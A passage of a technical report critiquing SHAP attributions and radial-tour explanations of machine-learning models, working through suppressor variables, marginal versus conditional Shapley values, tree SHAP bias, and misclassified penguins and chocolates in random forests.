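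The tour does better for some other observations. At (0.5, 1.2), which is also a plausible pair, the prediction is 0.5 and the conditional attribution is (−0.04, 0.54), so only the unused input has a positive attribution. The projection starts with a correlation of 0.88. As the weight of $x_2$ shrinks, the correlation falls to 0 and then to −1, because the weight of $x_1$ is negative and can't change sign. An analyst would surely notice that something was wrong but might not know what, since the same reversal can happen with a faithful attribution, as it did for $f = x_1 + x_2$ at (−1, −1).

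The prediction grid also has a drawback, because it includes points such as (2, −2), where the difference between the inputs is about nine standard deviations from its mean. This is harmless for a model with a known formula, but for a fitted model the grid may show behavior that is irrelevant to any real case.

### An input that is useful only in company

In $f = x_1$, the input $x_2$ varies with the prediction although the model doesn't use it. A model can also use an input that doesn't vary with its prediction. Let $s$ be a signal and $d$ a disturbance, independent and with equal variance. The inputs are $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ subtracts the disturbance and recovers exactly $s$, which is independent of $x_2$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses this construction to show how a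 model's weights can mislead.

The input $x_2$ has zero correlation with the prediction, so an analyst who screened the inputs one at a time would discard it. The model still needs $x_2$, because the only other input, $x_1 = s + d$, has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with $s$.

In a radial tour that starts from the model's own direction, removing $x_2$ lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.71, so the reading rule correctly identifies $x_2$ as important. Removing $x_1$ lowers the correlation to zero. Running the tour for both inputs therefore shows that $x_2$ predicts nothing alone but improves the prediction when combined with $x_1$. The effect is visible only if the disturbance $d$ is large enough. If $d$ has a tenth of the standard deviation of $s$, removing $x_2$ lowers the correlation only to 0.995.

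Starting from SHAP values is less reliable because they are contributions rather than slopes. At the observation (1, −1), where $s = 2$ and $d = -1$, the marginal SHAP values are 1 and 1. With the inputs on a common scale, as in the cheem viewer, the attribution projection has a correlation of 0.38 with the prediction. Removing $x_2$ raises the correlation to 0.71, so $x_2$ appears to weaken the relationship even though the model needs it. If $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed, removing $x_2$ weakens the relationship for about 59 percent of observations and strengthens it for the rest, although the model uses $x_2$ in the same way for all of them.

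Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's normal level differs between them. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and make a better diagnosis. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the result may wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

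Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this a fundamental fault in current attribution methods. They propose the statistical association property, which requires that an input receive credit only if it is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model is meant to predict. Shapley values don't have this property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the marginal and conditional Shapley values for a two-class version of the problem and found that both credit the suppressor. In the example with normally distributed $s$ and $d$, the marginal value of $x_2$ is $-x_2$ and the conditional value is $\tfrac14x_1 - \tfrac12x_2$.

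Whether that credit is an error depends on the question. It accurately describes the fitted model, since the coefficient of $x_2$ is −1 and changing only the number entered for $x_2$ changes the output. But if the disturbance changed in the world, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would change together and the output would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases call into question what it means for a model to "use" an input. They also warn against confirming an attribution by removing inputs and checking whether performance drops. Removing a suppressor does lower performance, so the test seems to support the attribution, even though the attribution does not show that the input is related to the target. The radial tour is a removal test of this kind, and a viewer who concludes from it that sex is related to the disease would make the mistake they describe.

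Their preferred remedy, the pattern method, replaces the model's weights with the covariance between each input and the model's output. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ this gives $x_2$ a score of zero, as intended. For $f = x_1$ with inputs correlated at 0.9, however, it gives scores of 1 and 0.9, which brings back the credit for an input the model doesn't use. The two constructed models are mirror images in this respect, as the figures for $x_2$ show when $s$ and $d$ have variance one:

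| Measure for $x_2$ | $f = x_1$, inputs correlated at 0.9 | $f = x_1 - x_2$, with $x_2$ a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient in the model | 0 | −1 |
| Covariance with the prediction | 0.9 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP value at (2, 2) | 0 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP value at (2, 2) | 0.9 | −0.5 |

The marginal value depends on the coefficient, and the pattern score depends on the covariance. The conditional value is nonzero in both columns because either one can make it nonzero.

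Gjølbye and colleagues extend the pattern method to nonlinear models with PatternLocal, which first fits a linear approximation near the observation, as LIME does, and then measures how the inputs vary with the output of that approximation among nearby data. In one test, the correct label depended on whether two hidden signals had the same sign. The two inputs that carried the signals also contained a disturbance, and a third input contained only the disturbance. LIME, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method for estimating SHAP values, all assigned substantial importance to the third input, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none. Pattern scores are a poor starting point for a tour, however. In the linear suppressor example, they reduce the projection to $x_1$ alone, whose correlation with the prediction is only 0.71.

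### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

The faithful attribution for $f = x_1$ is the marginal one, and Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values on this ground. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number that a program receives as input. Height and weight influence each other in people, but changing the number entered for height does not change the number entered for weight. The marginal version therefore measures an input's effect on the output by setting that input and leaving the others with their natural distribution. This does not require knowing how the features affect each other in the world, because the only causal relation that matters here is between the program's inputs and its output. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a formal advantage of the marginal version, which, unlike the conditional one, guarantees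 a value of zero for any input that never changes the prediction.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* goes further and shows that, with two inputs, conditional values implicitly average the credit under two causal assumptions. If $x_1$ caused $x_2$, the credit at (2, 2) would be (2, 0). If $x_2$ caused $x_1$, it would be (0.2, 1.8), since $x_2$ would account for 1.8 of the prediction before $x_1$ added anything. The average is (1.1, 0.9). The two assumptions contradict each other, and both may be false if a third factor causes both inputs. The paper concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and that analysts should avoid it.

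Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence, which is weaker than their argument. In one experiment, they repeatedly picked four of the 561 variables in a dataset of smartphone motion measurements, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared marginal and conditional Shapley values with the true contribution, which they took to be $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. For a linear model, that is the formula for the marginal value, so the marginal values had to match it, apart from estimation error. The experiment can show how far conditional values differ from marginal ones, but not which are right.

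The best argument for conditional values is that marginal values depend on what a model does where there are no data, as the earlier comparison of $x_1$ with $x_1x_2$ showed. The same problem arises when the correlation is imperfect. Let a model $h$ return $x_1$ when the two inputs differ by less than 2 and return 0 otherwise. With a correlation of 0.9, the inputs differ by 2 or more in about eight observations out of a million, so $h$ almost always returns the same value as $f = x_1$. Yet the marginal attribution at (2, 2) is (2, 0) for $f$ and (1.30, 0.70) for $h$. The conditional attribution is (1.1, 0.9) for both, to within rounding. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, warn that even a model with no error in training or testing can have misleading marginal values for this reason.

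The other argument is that sometimes the goal is to find dependence through a correlated input. Kumar and colleagues connect conditional values with earlier work on redlining, in which a lender that never looks at race discriminates through a proxy for it. A value of zero for race would correctly describe the lender's formula but wouldn't help an auditor find the discrimination. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* defends the conditional version on similar grounds. It argues that evaluating the model at impossible points is a real drawback when the question is which inputs carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. It presents the two versions as answers to different questions and calls the choice between them "not a settled matter".

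Kumar and colleagues object to both. They criticize conditional values partly because adding a redundant input changes the attribution. Suppose the analyst of $f = x_1$ includes $x_3$, an exact copy of $x_2$. The model still uses only $x_1$ and every prediction stays the same, but the conditional attribution changes from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.6, 0.6). The two unused inputs together now receive more credit than $x_1$. With nine copies of $x_2$ in total, $x_1$ would keep only 0.38 of the 2 units. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results because they counted the inputs differently.

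Their other objections apply even when the inputs are independent and the two versions coincide. If a model multiplies independent inputs that have mean zero, every input receives an equal share of the prediction. For $x_1x_2$ at (10, 0.1), each gets 0.5, although one value is extreme and the other is close to average. Shapley values also don't reliably indicate what to change. In their example, the model is $2 - (x-1)^2$ and $x$ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. At $x = 1$, the SHAP value is 2, so a high $x$ appears to have helped. But the prediction is already at its maximum, so raising $x$ would lower it.

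Taufiq and colleagues, among others, have proposed a compromise. They set the revealed inputs as the marginal version does, but average only over points that lie close to the data. This protects against models like $h$, but not fully against false credit. If "close to the data" means that the inputs differ by less than 1, which holds for about 97 percent of observations, the attribution for $f = x_1$ at (2, 2) becomes (1.24, 0.76). Excluding unlikely combinations restores the correlation, so knowing $x_2$ again restricts what $x_1$ can be. Any region that leaves out the unrealistic points has this effect.

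Other proposals add knowledge that the data don't contain. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model in which the first input determines the second but not the other way around. Half of the second input's marginal attribution moves to the first. The second input therefore correctly gets zero when the model doesn't use it, but the first gets half of the second input's credit even when the model doesn't use the first. Assuming a one-way dependence thus prevents the error in the constructed example for only one of the two inputs.

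Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use causal knowledge to deal with suppressors. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring a patient's blood glucose after breakfast. Glucose rises with diabetes and with the carbohydrates in the meal. Conditional Shapley values for predicting diabetes from both measurements suggest that a large breakfast lowers the risk, because the meal can explain a high reading without diabetes. Martin and Haufe instead compute how informative each input is when the others are set by intervention rather than observed, and the breakfast's attribution is then zero. Their method requires a diagram of what causes what. They reject the simpler remedy of judging each input separately, because some inputs matter only in combination. For example, if two independent inputs are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, neither alone helps predict their product.

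The marginal version is the better choice for someone who wants to know what a fitted model computes, while the conditional version is better for someone who wants to know what they can learn about the prediction from the inputs. Chen, Covert and colleagues likewise recommend choosing between the versions by purpose. They compare the problem to correlated inputs in ordinary regression, where different coefficients can fit the data equally well.

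### Computing both values instead

An analyst who suspects that correlation has distorted an attribution could compute both versions and compare them. For $f = x_1$ at (2, 2), the attribution to $x_2$ is 0 in one version and 0.9 in the other. This difference is much easier to see than the change from 0.98 to 1.00 in the tour, and it correctly suggests that the nonzero attribution to $x_2$ comes from its correlation with $x_1$.

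The comparison also has limits. By the formula for linear models, the two versions agree whenever $\beta_2x_1 = \beta_1x_2$, however strong the correlation. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at (2, 2), both give (2, 2). Agreement means only that the choice of version makes no difference for that observation. The comparison is also less informative for a model like $h$, where $x_2$ gets 0.70 from one version and 0.90 from the other. The gap is small and both values are well above zero, so an analyst would conclude that the model relies on $x_2$, although it does so only at points that practically never occur. In the suppressor example at (2, 2), the values of −2 and −0.5 for $x_2$ show that the inputs are dependent, but only the tour from the model's direction shows that $x_2$ is useless by itself.

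The amount of computation depends mostly on the conditional values. In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) estimated both versions for the same models on five datasets. For the conditional version, they treated the inputs as jointly normal, which makes the missing values easy to generate. This assumption may be wrong, and Chen, Covert and colleagues note that the error is hard to measure because the true conditional expectations are unknown except in very simple cases. For tree-based models, common software already approximates both versions.

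Random error is another difficulty. Most programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of input combinations, so two runs on the same observation can rank the inputs differently. A gap between the marginal and conditional values may be only this noise. Goldwasser and Hooker reduce it by also estimating the Shapley values of a simple approximation to the model, whose exact values are known. They use the error in that estimate to correct the estimate for the original model, which in some cases cut the variance by as much as 90 percent. The correction adds almost no computation for the marginal version. The conditional version needs a lengthy calculation first, but the result can be reused for every later observation. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that two current packages for conditional Shapley methods provide no confidence intervals with established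 guarantees.

Comparing the two versions is therefore quicker to read than a tour but usually slower to compute, since the tour needs only one attribution. If the analyst can run the model, changing $x_2$ alone, within the range that is plausible given $x_1$, and seeing how the prediction responds takes less computation than either. Among observations with $x_1 = 2$ in the first example, about 95 percent have $x_2$ between 0.9 and 2.7. Both $f = x_1$ and $h$ return 2 over that whole range, so neither depends on $x_2$ there. In the suppressor example, with normal $s$ and $d$ of variance one, the corresponding range is from −0.4 to 2.4, and the prediction falls from 2.4 to −0.4 as $x_2$ rises through it. A few predictions are thus enough to separate cases that the conditional attribution does not distinguish. The check fails only when the inputs are so closely related that fixing one leaves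 the other no room to vary, and then the observed data can't separate their effects either.

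## A misclassified penguin in a random forest

With real data, nobody knows the correct attribution in advance. Spyrison and colleagues' first case is a random forest of 125 trees that identifies penguin species from bill length, bill depth, flipper length and body mass. The data cover 333 penguins from near Palmer Station in Antarctica: 146 Adelies, 68 Chinstraps and 119 Gentoos. The forest classified penguin 243, a Gentoo, as a Chinstrap. The researchers used the radial tour to find out which measurement was responsible.

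The measurements are correlated, and some correlations change sign between a single species and the whole dataset:

| Pair of measurements | All birds | Adelie | Chinstrap | Gentoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill length, bill depth | −0.24 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Bill length, flipper length | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Bill length, body mass | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Bill depth, flipper length | −0.58 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
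| Bill depth, body mass | −0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Flipper length, body mass | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

These figures are for the 342 birds in the public dataset that have all four measurements. The set of 333 also excludes nine birds whose sex is unknown.

Within each species, a bird that is large in one measurement tends to be large in the others. Across species, Gentoos are the heaviest and have the longest flippers, but they have the shallowest bills. Their flippers average 217 mm, against 196 mm for Chinstraps, and their bills average 15.0 mm in depth, against 18.4 mm. Bill length hardly separates the two species, averaging 47.5 mm for Gentoos and 48.8 mm for Chinstraps. A forest can recognize a Gentoo by its flippers, bill depth or weight, so there are several ways to divide credit for the prediction among these features.

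### Short flippers

The SHAP values for penguin 243 gave most of the weight to bill length and bill depth, and little to flipper length and body mass. In the attribution projection, the bird looked much more like a Gentoo than a Chinstrap. Spyrison and colleagues concluded that this combination of measurements was not particularly useful for explaining the error. They learned nothing from varying the weights of bill length and bill depth, and then tried flipper length. As its weight grew, the bird moved to where Chinstraps are more common than Gentoos. A scatterplot of flipper length against bill length showed that the bird's flippers were unusually short for a Gentoo, which they took as confirmation that flipper length was vital to the mistake.

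The end of that animation shows only the bird's flipper length. In *getting started with cheem*, which uses the same bird as its example, flipper length has the full weight by the eighth frame and the other variables have none. The bird's position at that point would therefore be the same for any attribution of any model. The scatterplot also has flipper length on one of its axes, so it confirms that the flippers are short but is not independent evidence that they caused the error.

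The small SHAP value for flipper length may already have explained the error. In a talk about what seems to be the same bird, Cook notes that the model used only a small component of flipper length for it, unlike for other Gentoos, and calls this a mistake. But the forest may still have taken flipper length into account. Long flippers push its prediction toward Gentoo, so a Gentoo with short flippers gets little of that push.

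Suppose, hypothetically, that bill length, bill depth, flipper length and body mass contribute 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.13 toward "Gentoo" for a typical Gentoo, and 0.20, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05 for the misclassified bird. The misclassified bird's largest contributions come from its bill, but its total is 0.53 lower, and flipper length accounts for 0.35 of that difference. If the real values were like this, the attribution was correct and only seemed to miss the flippers. An analyst could have seen this by comparing the two birds' attributions, without a tour.

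### How tree SHAP handles correlated inputs

That reading assumes the SHAP values are accurate. Spyrison and colleagues computed them with tree SHAP, which has known errors when inputs are correlated.

A decision tree sends an observation through a series of splits, such as "flipper length at most 206 mm", to a leaf with a fixed prediction. Computing a Shapley value requires the expected prediction when only some inputs are known. The algorithm follows the observation's branch at splits on known inputs. At other splits, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of the training data that took it. It then takes the weighted sum of the predictions at the leaves it reaches, and for a forest it averages these sums over the trees. According to ModelOriented, the group that develops the R package treeshap, an optimized version of this calculation takes polynomial rather than exponential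 time.

This is the path-dependent version of tree SHAP, which is meant to approximate conditional Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues note that it estimates the conditional expectations from information computed during training, without sampling. The shares at a split come only from the observations that reached it, so they reflect some of the correlation with inputs higher in the tree. But they don't reflect what a known input lower down implies about an unknown one above it. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem and traces it to an implicit assumption that the input at a split is independent of the remaining inputs.

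A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let two inputs each be 0 or 1, with both equal to 1 in 40 percent of cases, both equal to 0 in another 40 percent, and each mixed combination in 10 percent. The model predicts 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. One tree can compute this by splitting on $x_1$ first, and another by splitting on $x_2$ first. For the observation (1, 1), the expected predictions and SHAP values are:

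| | Tree SHAP, $x_1$ split first | Tree SHAP, $x_2$ split first | Exact marginal | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only $x_1$ known | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Only $x_2$ known | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of $x_1$ | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SHAP value of $x_2$ | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The trees make identical predictions, and both exact versions give the inputs equal credit. Tree SHAP gives three times as much credit to the input the tree splits on first, because it uses the conditional expectation when only that input is known and the marginal expectation when only the other is known.

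*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs a similar pair of trees. They compute the same function, but tree SHAP ranks their inputs in opposite orders. The two trees also score almost the same on the measures that a fitting algorithm uses to choose splits, so an analyst could get either one by chance. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves the same point with another pair. In simulations, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) found that tree SHAP accounts for only part of the dependence between inputs and can be highly inaccurate.

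The errors may be smaller for random forests than for the boosted trees in those simulations. In an online discussion, *TreeSHAP for conditional expectations of variable subsets*, a user who tried to reproduce one of the experiments saw some improvement with random forests, though not enough to match a method that assumes normally distributed inputs. A forest averages over many trees, which can cancel the errors if the trees have different first splits, but not if most of them split on the same input first. In the example above, an equal mixture of the two trees gives exactly 0.30 and 0.30. In the same discussion, Salim Amoukou, who co-wrote a theoretical analysis of the algorithm, calls it very biased.

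The treeshap package, which produced the penguin attributions, computes the path-dependent version. For each split or leaf, it stores the number of reference observations that reach that point, called the cover (Mayer, Komisarczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Compute SHAP Values for Your Tree-Based Models Using the 'TreeSHAP' Algorithm*). The function that calculates the SHAP values receives the observations to explain, the trees and these counts, but not the rows of reference data that the marginal version would need to fill in the unknown inputs. The package used the same counts at the time of the penguin analysis, as Spyrison (2022) documents in *Interactively Explore the Support of Local Explanations with the Radial Tour*.

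The SHAP values for penguin 243 are therefore neither exact marginal nor exact conditional values. Flipper length and bill depth both separate Gentoos from Chinstraps, and how credit is divided between them could partly depend on which one the trees tended to split on first. Nobody has published exact values for this bird for comparison, and the tour can't reveal such an error.

### Which prediction the attribution explains

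The attribution may also explain a numerical prediction rather than the choice between Chinstrap and Gentoo. In *getting started with cheem*, Spyrison converts the species to numbers before fitting the forest, with 1 for Adelie, 2 for Chinstrap and 3 for Gentoo. The R function randomForest fits a regression when the response is numerical. Each tree predicts a number, the forest averages these numbers, and the cheem package rounds the average to get a species.

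This conversion probably applies to the published case, although the paper describes the model as a classifier and doesn't mention the conversion. ModelOriented (2026) records that a fix to how treeshap handles randomForest classifiers was made in October 2023, after the penguin analysis. The manual by Mayer and colleagues describes support for randomForest classifiers with two classes, whereas the penguin data have three.

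The numbering puts Chinstraps between Adelies and Gentoos only because the species are numbered alphabetically. If 70 percent of the trees predict Gentoo and 30 percent predict Adelie, the average is 2.4, which rounds to Chinstrap, although no tree predicted that species. The SHAP values of such a forest explain why the average is above or below the overall mean of about 1.92. They don't separately explain why the bird was classified as one species rather than another.

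The SHAP values that Spyrison and colleagues used to explain the penguin's misclassification may even explain a correct prediction. Each tree in a forest trains on a random resample that leaves out about 37 percent of the birds. Analysts usually judge a forest by its out-of-bag predictions, which use only the trees that didn't train on the bird in question. The cheem package seems to have identified errors this way, because the way its code requests predictions from randomForest returns the out-of-bag ones. But Spyrison's thesis chapter, *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using the Radial tour*, shows that the SHAP values cover all the trees, which would include those that trained on the penguin.

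This could change the predicted species. About 79 of the 125 trees would have trained on penguin 243. The package's settings let trees grow until a leaf contains a single bird, so those 79 trees would nearly always predict its true value of 3. If the other 46 trees averaged 2.4, the out-of-bag prediction would be Chinstrap, but the average over all the trees would be (79 × 3 + 46 × 2.4)/125 = 2.78, which rounds to Gentoo. For the whole forest to predict Chinstrap, the 46 trees would have to average less than about 1.64. So the tour quite possibly started from an explanation of a Gentoo prediction. Anyone with the fitted forest could check this by computing its prediction for penguin 243.

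### Whether the bird looks like a Chinstrap

Cook and Laa apparently describe the same bird in *Diagnostics for classification models*, a chapter of their online textbook. They don't give its row number, but they fitted a random forest to the same four measurements of 333 penguins, and it misclassified only one Gentoo, also as a Chinstrap. Their forest treated species as categories, so this kind of error doesn't depend on numbering the species.

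Cook and Laa looked at the bird in tours of two-dimensional projections, without using attributions. In a grand tour, it always moved with the other Gentoos, though sometimes at the edge of the group, on the side closer to the Chinstraps. In the final view of a guided tour, which searches for projections that separate the species, it was well inside the Gentoo group. They conclude that the forest should have classified it correctly, since a wide gap separates Gentoos from the other species. They attribute the error to the trees, which split on one variable at a time and so make poor use of the covariance within each species. They find the forest's confusions between Adelies and Chinstraps reasonable, however, because those birds lie where the two groups meet.

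Spyrison and colleagues also mention one-variable splits, but they describe the bird as hard to classify. The two accounts are compatible if the bird is unusual in its flipper length but not in the combination of its measurements. The averages for Gentoos and Chinstraps are about 3.2 within-species standard deviations apart on flipper length alone, and about 3.3 on bill depth. If we standardize both measurements and subtract bill depth from flipper length, the averages are nearly 8 standard deviations apart. The subtraction cancels much of the variation in body size, because the measurements are positively correlated within each species, while the differences between the species add up.

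A small Gentoo might have flippers two standard deviations shorter than the Gentoo average and a correspondingly shallow bill. On flipper length alone, it is closer to the average Chinstrap than to the average Gentoo, but on the combined measure of flipper length and bill depth, it is within one standard deviation of the average Gentoo. A tree that first splits birds at a flipper length of 206 mm, then divides the short-flippered ones into Adelies and Chinstraps by bill length, could classify this Gentoo as a Chinstrap because it never uses bill depth. A radial tour that ends on flipper length alone shows the bird much as this tree's first split treats it, while a tour through many combinations of variables shows that it is clearly a Gentoo.

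### Testing the explanation

Both accounts infer the cause of the error from the bird's position among the data. That position suggests the hypothesis that short flippers caused the error, but doesn't test it, because the bird's flippers would be just as short if a model classified it correctly.

To test directly whether short flippers contributed to the error, the analyst could enter longer flippers for penguin 243, leave its other measurements unchanged, and recompute the out-of-bag prediction. If the prediction changed to Gentoo at a flipper length plausible for a bird with those other measurements, the short flippers would be part of the cause. The analyst should then make similar changes to the other measurements. If a slightly shallower bill or a higher body mass also corrected the prediction, singling out the flippers would be misleading. The analyst could also look at other Gentoos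 with short flippers. If the forest classified them correctly, short flippers alone were not enough to cause the error.

Cook and Laa's explanation has some support from another model. They report that linear discriminant analysis, which does use the covariance within species, captures the gap between Gentoos and the other penguins very well. A more specific test would be to add a combined measurement, such as standardized flipper length minus bill depth, to the inputs and refit the forest. If the new forest classified the bird correctly, the lack of such combinations would be a likely cause of the error. Both hypotheses could be true, since the original forest might classify the bird correctly if its flippers were longer, and the new forest might do so using the combined measurement.

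### Trying variables until one fits

Spyrison and colleagues report that flipper length was the third measurement they tried. They recommend starting with the inputs that have the largest attributions, as they did here. But an analyst who tries variables until one makes an observation resemble its predicted class will often find such a variable by chance.

This happens easily in the penguin data. Roughly four in ten Gentoos have a bill length closer to the Chinstrap average than to the Gentoo average. Any of these birds would look somewhat like a Chinstrap if bill length were given the full weight, although Cook and Laa's forest classified 118 of the 119 Gentoos correctly. Flipper length is better evidence, because only about one Gentoo in twenty would be on the Chinstrap side if flipper lengths were normally distributed. But with four independent measurements, each with a one-in-twenty chance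 of an accidental match, 19 percent of birds would match on at least one. With ten measurements, 40 percent would. Correlated measurements tend to match together, which lowers these percentages but also makes a match on one of them weaker evidence of which one the model used.

Misclassified observations make accidental matches even more likely. An analyst picks such an observation because the model got it wrong, so it is probably unusual in several ways. The analyst is therefore likely to find an unusual measurement, but others may have contributed more to the error.

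One safeguard is to choose the variable before seeing the animation. The cheem package's default rule allows this because it uses only the attributions of the primary and comparison observations. The tutorial applies the rule to penguin 243 and penguin 169, a correctly classified Gentoo with similar measurements, and then uses flipper length. If the rule picked flipper length, the choice didn't depend on how the projections looked, and the match is more convincing than it seems from the paper's account of a third attempt. But the analyst still chooses the comparison penguin, and a different one could lead to a different variable. Repeating the calculation with several similar Gentoos would show whether the choice of flipper length depends on penguin 169.

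## Two misclassified chocolates

Spyrison and colleagues' second case has more inputs than the penguin case and far fewer observations. It covers 88 chocolates, with ten measurements per 100 grams: calories, calories from fat, total fat, saturated fat, cholesterol, sodium, carbohydrates, fiber, sugars and protein. According to *Package ‘cheem’* (Spyrison, 2022), students in a course Cook taught at Iowa State University compiled the data from manufacturers' websites around 2015. A random forest of 125 trees predicts whether each chocolate is milk or dark. Several inputs carry much of the same information. Fat supplies about nine calories per gram, so calories from fat is roughly nine times total fat in grams.

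### A dark chocolate without fiber

Chocolate 22 is dark, but the forest predicted milk. Its attribution has a large negative value for fiber and fairly large positive values for sugars and calories, so the attribution projection places high-fiber chocolates on the left and sugary, high-calorie ones on the right. Most dark chocolates therefore fall on the left, and most milk chocolates fall further right. Chocolate 22 lies among the dark ones, and Spyrison and colleagues concluded that the attribution doesn't help explain the prediction.

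For comparison they used chocolate 7, a dark chocolate that the forest classified correctly. It also looks dark in the projection, but its attribution differs from chocolate 22's mainly in fiber. When they reduced the weight of sugars to zero, fiber dominated the projection and chocolate 22 was closer to the bulk of the milk chocolates. They concluded that fiber caused the error, since chocolate 22 is a rare dark chocolate with none.

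The comparison with chocolate 7 had pointed to fiber before the tour began. In the attribution, fiber has the opposite sign from sugars and calories, so if one side pushed the prediction toward milk, the other pushed it toward dark. Spyrison and colleagues therefore can't be right to name all three as most responsible for the incorrect prediction.

Negative values probably push the prediction toward milk. That would fit a chocolate without fiber, as well as the large negative values for sodium and fiber reported for other milk chocolates. However, the example in Spyrison's manual codes dark as 1 and milk as 2, which would make negative values push toward dark. An analyst would have to check the coding used for the actual forest. The tour can't show which coding was used, because reversing it flips every sign and only mirrors the plot.

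If negative values do push toward milk, the attribution makes sense, with the missing fiber counting toward milk and the sugars and calories toward dark. It also fits the chocolate's position among the dark ones, because it almost certainly explains a prediction of "dark". As with penguin 243, about 79 of the 125 trees would have trained on chocolate 22. Nearly all of those would predict dark, giving dark a majority even if the other 46 trees all predicted milk.

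The error must therefore come from the out-of-bag prediction, but the SHAP values explain the whole forest's prediction. So the authors dismissed the attribution for failing to explain an error that the whole forest probably didn't make.

### What had to happen when sugars left

Removing sugars from the projection enlarges all the other weights by the same factor. Suppose fiber starts at −0.6, and sugars and calories at 0.5 each. Without sugars, fiber goes to −0.69 and calories to 0.58. Fiber's bar grows the most because it was already the longest, so its growth is not evidence that the forest relied on fiber.

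In the cheem viewer, this growth doesn't move the points because, as Spyrison explains, the tour function by default centers each frame and rescales it to standard deviations, which cancels the common factor. The plot changes only because sugars no longer contribute to it.

Chocolate 22 resembles dark chocolate when sugars are taken into account and milk chocolate when they aren't. The simplest explanation is that it is low in sugar, like most dark chocolates, and low in fiber, like most milk chocolates. An analyst could read both facts from its row in the data table. To test whether its low fiber caused the error, the analyst would again have to change only that value and recompute the out-of-bag prediction.

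The fiber value of zero may be wrong. Cocoa solids contain fiber, so it is hard to see how a dark chocolate could have none. The website may not have listed fiber, or someone may have entered a missing value as zero. The forest's mistake would then come from an error in the data. The chocolate's label could reveal such an error, which neither the attribution nor the tour can detect.

### A milk chocolate and its sodium

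Chocolate 84 is a milk chocolate that the forest classified as dark. In its attribution projection, it looks as much like a dark chocolate as a milk one, while chocolate 71, a correctly classified milk chocolate, is more clearly milk. The two attributions differ most in sodium and fiber, for which chocolate 84 has values close to zero. When Spyrison and colleagues increased the weight of sodium, chocolate 84 moved toward the milk chocolates. They concluded that the model hadn't adequately accounted for sodium.

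Their discussion section gives the chocolate's lowish sodium as the reason, rather than a fault in the model. The two explanations are compatible if chocolate 84 has less sodium than most milk chocolates but more than most dark ones. In that case, an attribution near zero could be correct, since an intermediate amount of sodium is weak evidence for either type. Giving sodium more weight in the projection doesn't show that the forest should have given it more weight.

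When a starting weight is near zero, a tiny error in the SHAP value can also determine whether the tour adds that input to the others or subtracts it, because the tour preserves the weight's sign. Suppose that a chocolate is one standard deviation above average both on sodium and on the weighted sum of the other inputs, and that the two are uncorrelated. If sodium's weight starts at 0.02 and rises to 0.6, the chocolate ends up at 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If the weight starts at −0.02, it goes to −0.6 and the chocolate ends up at −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2. The two pictures are mirror images once all the weight is on sodium, but earlier frames can lead to different conclusions.

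The focus on sodium also leaves out the inputs that the attribution emphasized. *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using the Radial tour* reports that calories from fat and total fat, the two inputs that measure nearly the same thing, both had high attribution values for chocolate 84 but were unimportant for chocolate 22.

### Two columns for the same fat

An example constructed for this report shows how such duplication changes the display. Suppose a model's prediction is the sum of two independent, standardized inputs, fat and sodium. For an observation one standard deviation above average on both, the attribution is (1, 1). If an exact copy of fat is added and the model splits fat's coefficient equally between the two columns, the predictions stay the same, but the attribution becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1).

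In a bar chart, each fat column now looks half as important as sodium. The attribution projection doesn't change, because the two columns have identical values and their weights add up. Its scaled weights are (0.41, 0.41, 0.82), which is the same as 0.82 for fat and 0.82 for sodium. But removing a single column does change the picture:

| Frame | Fat | Copy of fat | Sodium | Correlation with the prediction |
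|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| One fat column removed | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Both fat columns removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Sodium removed | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

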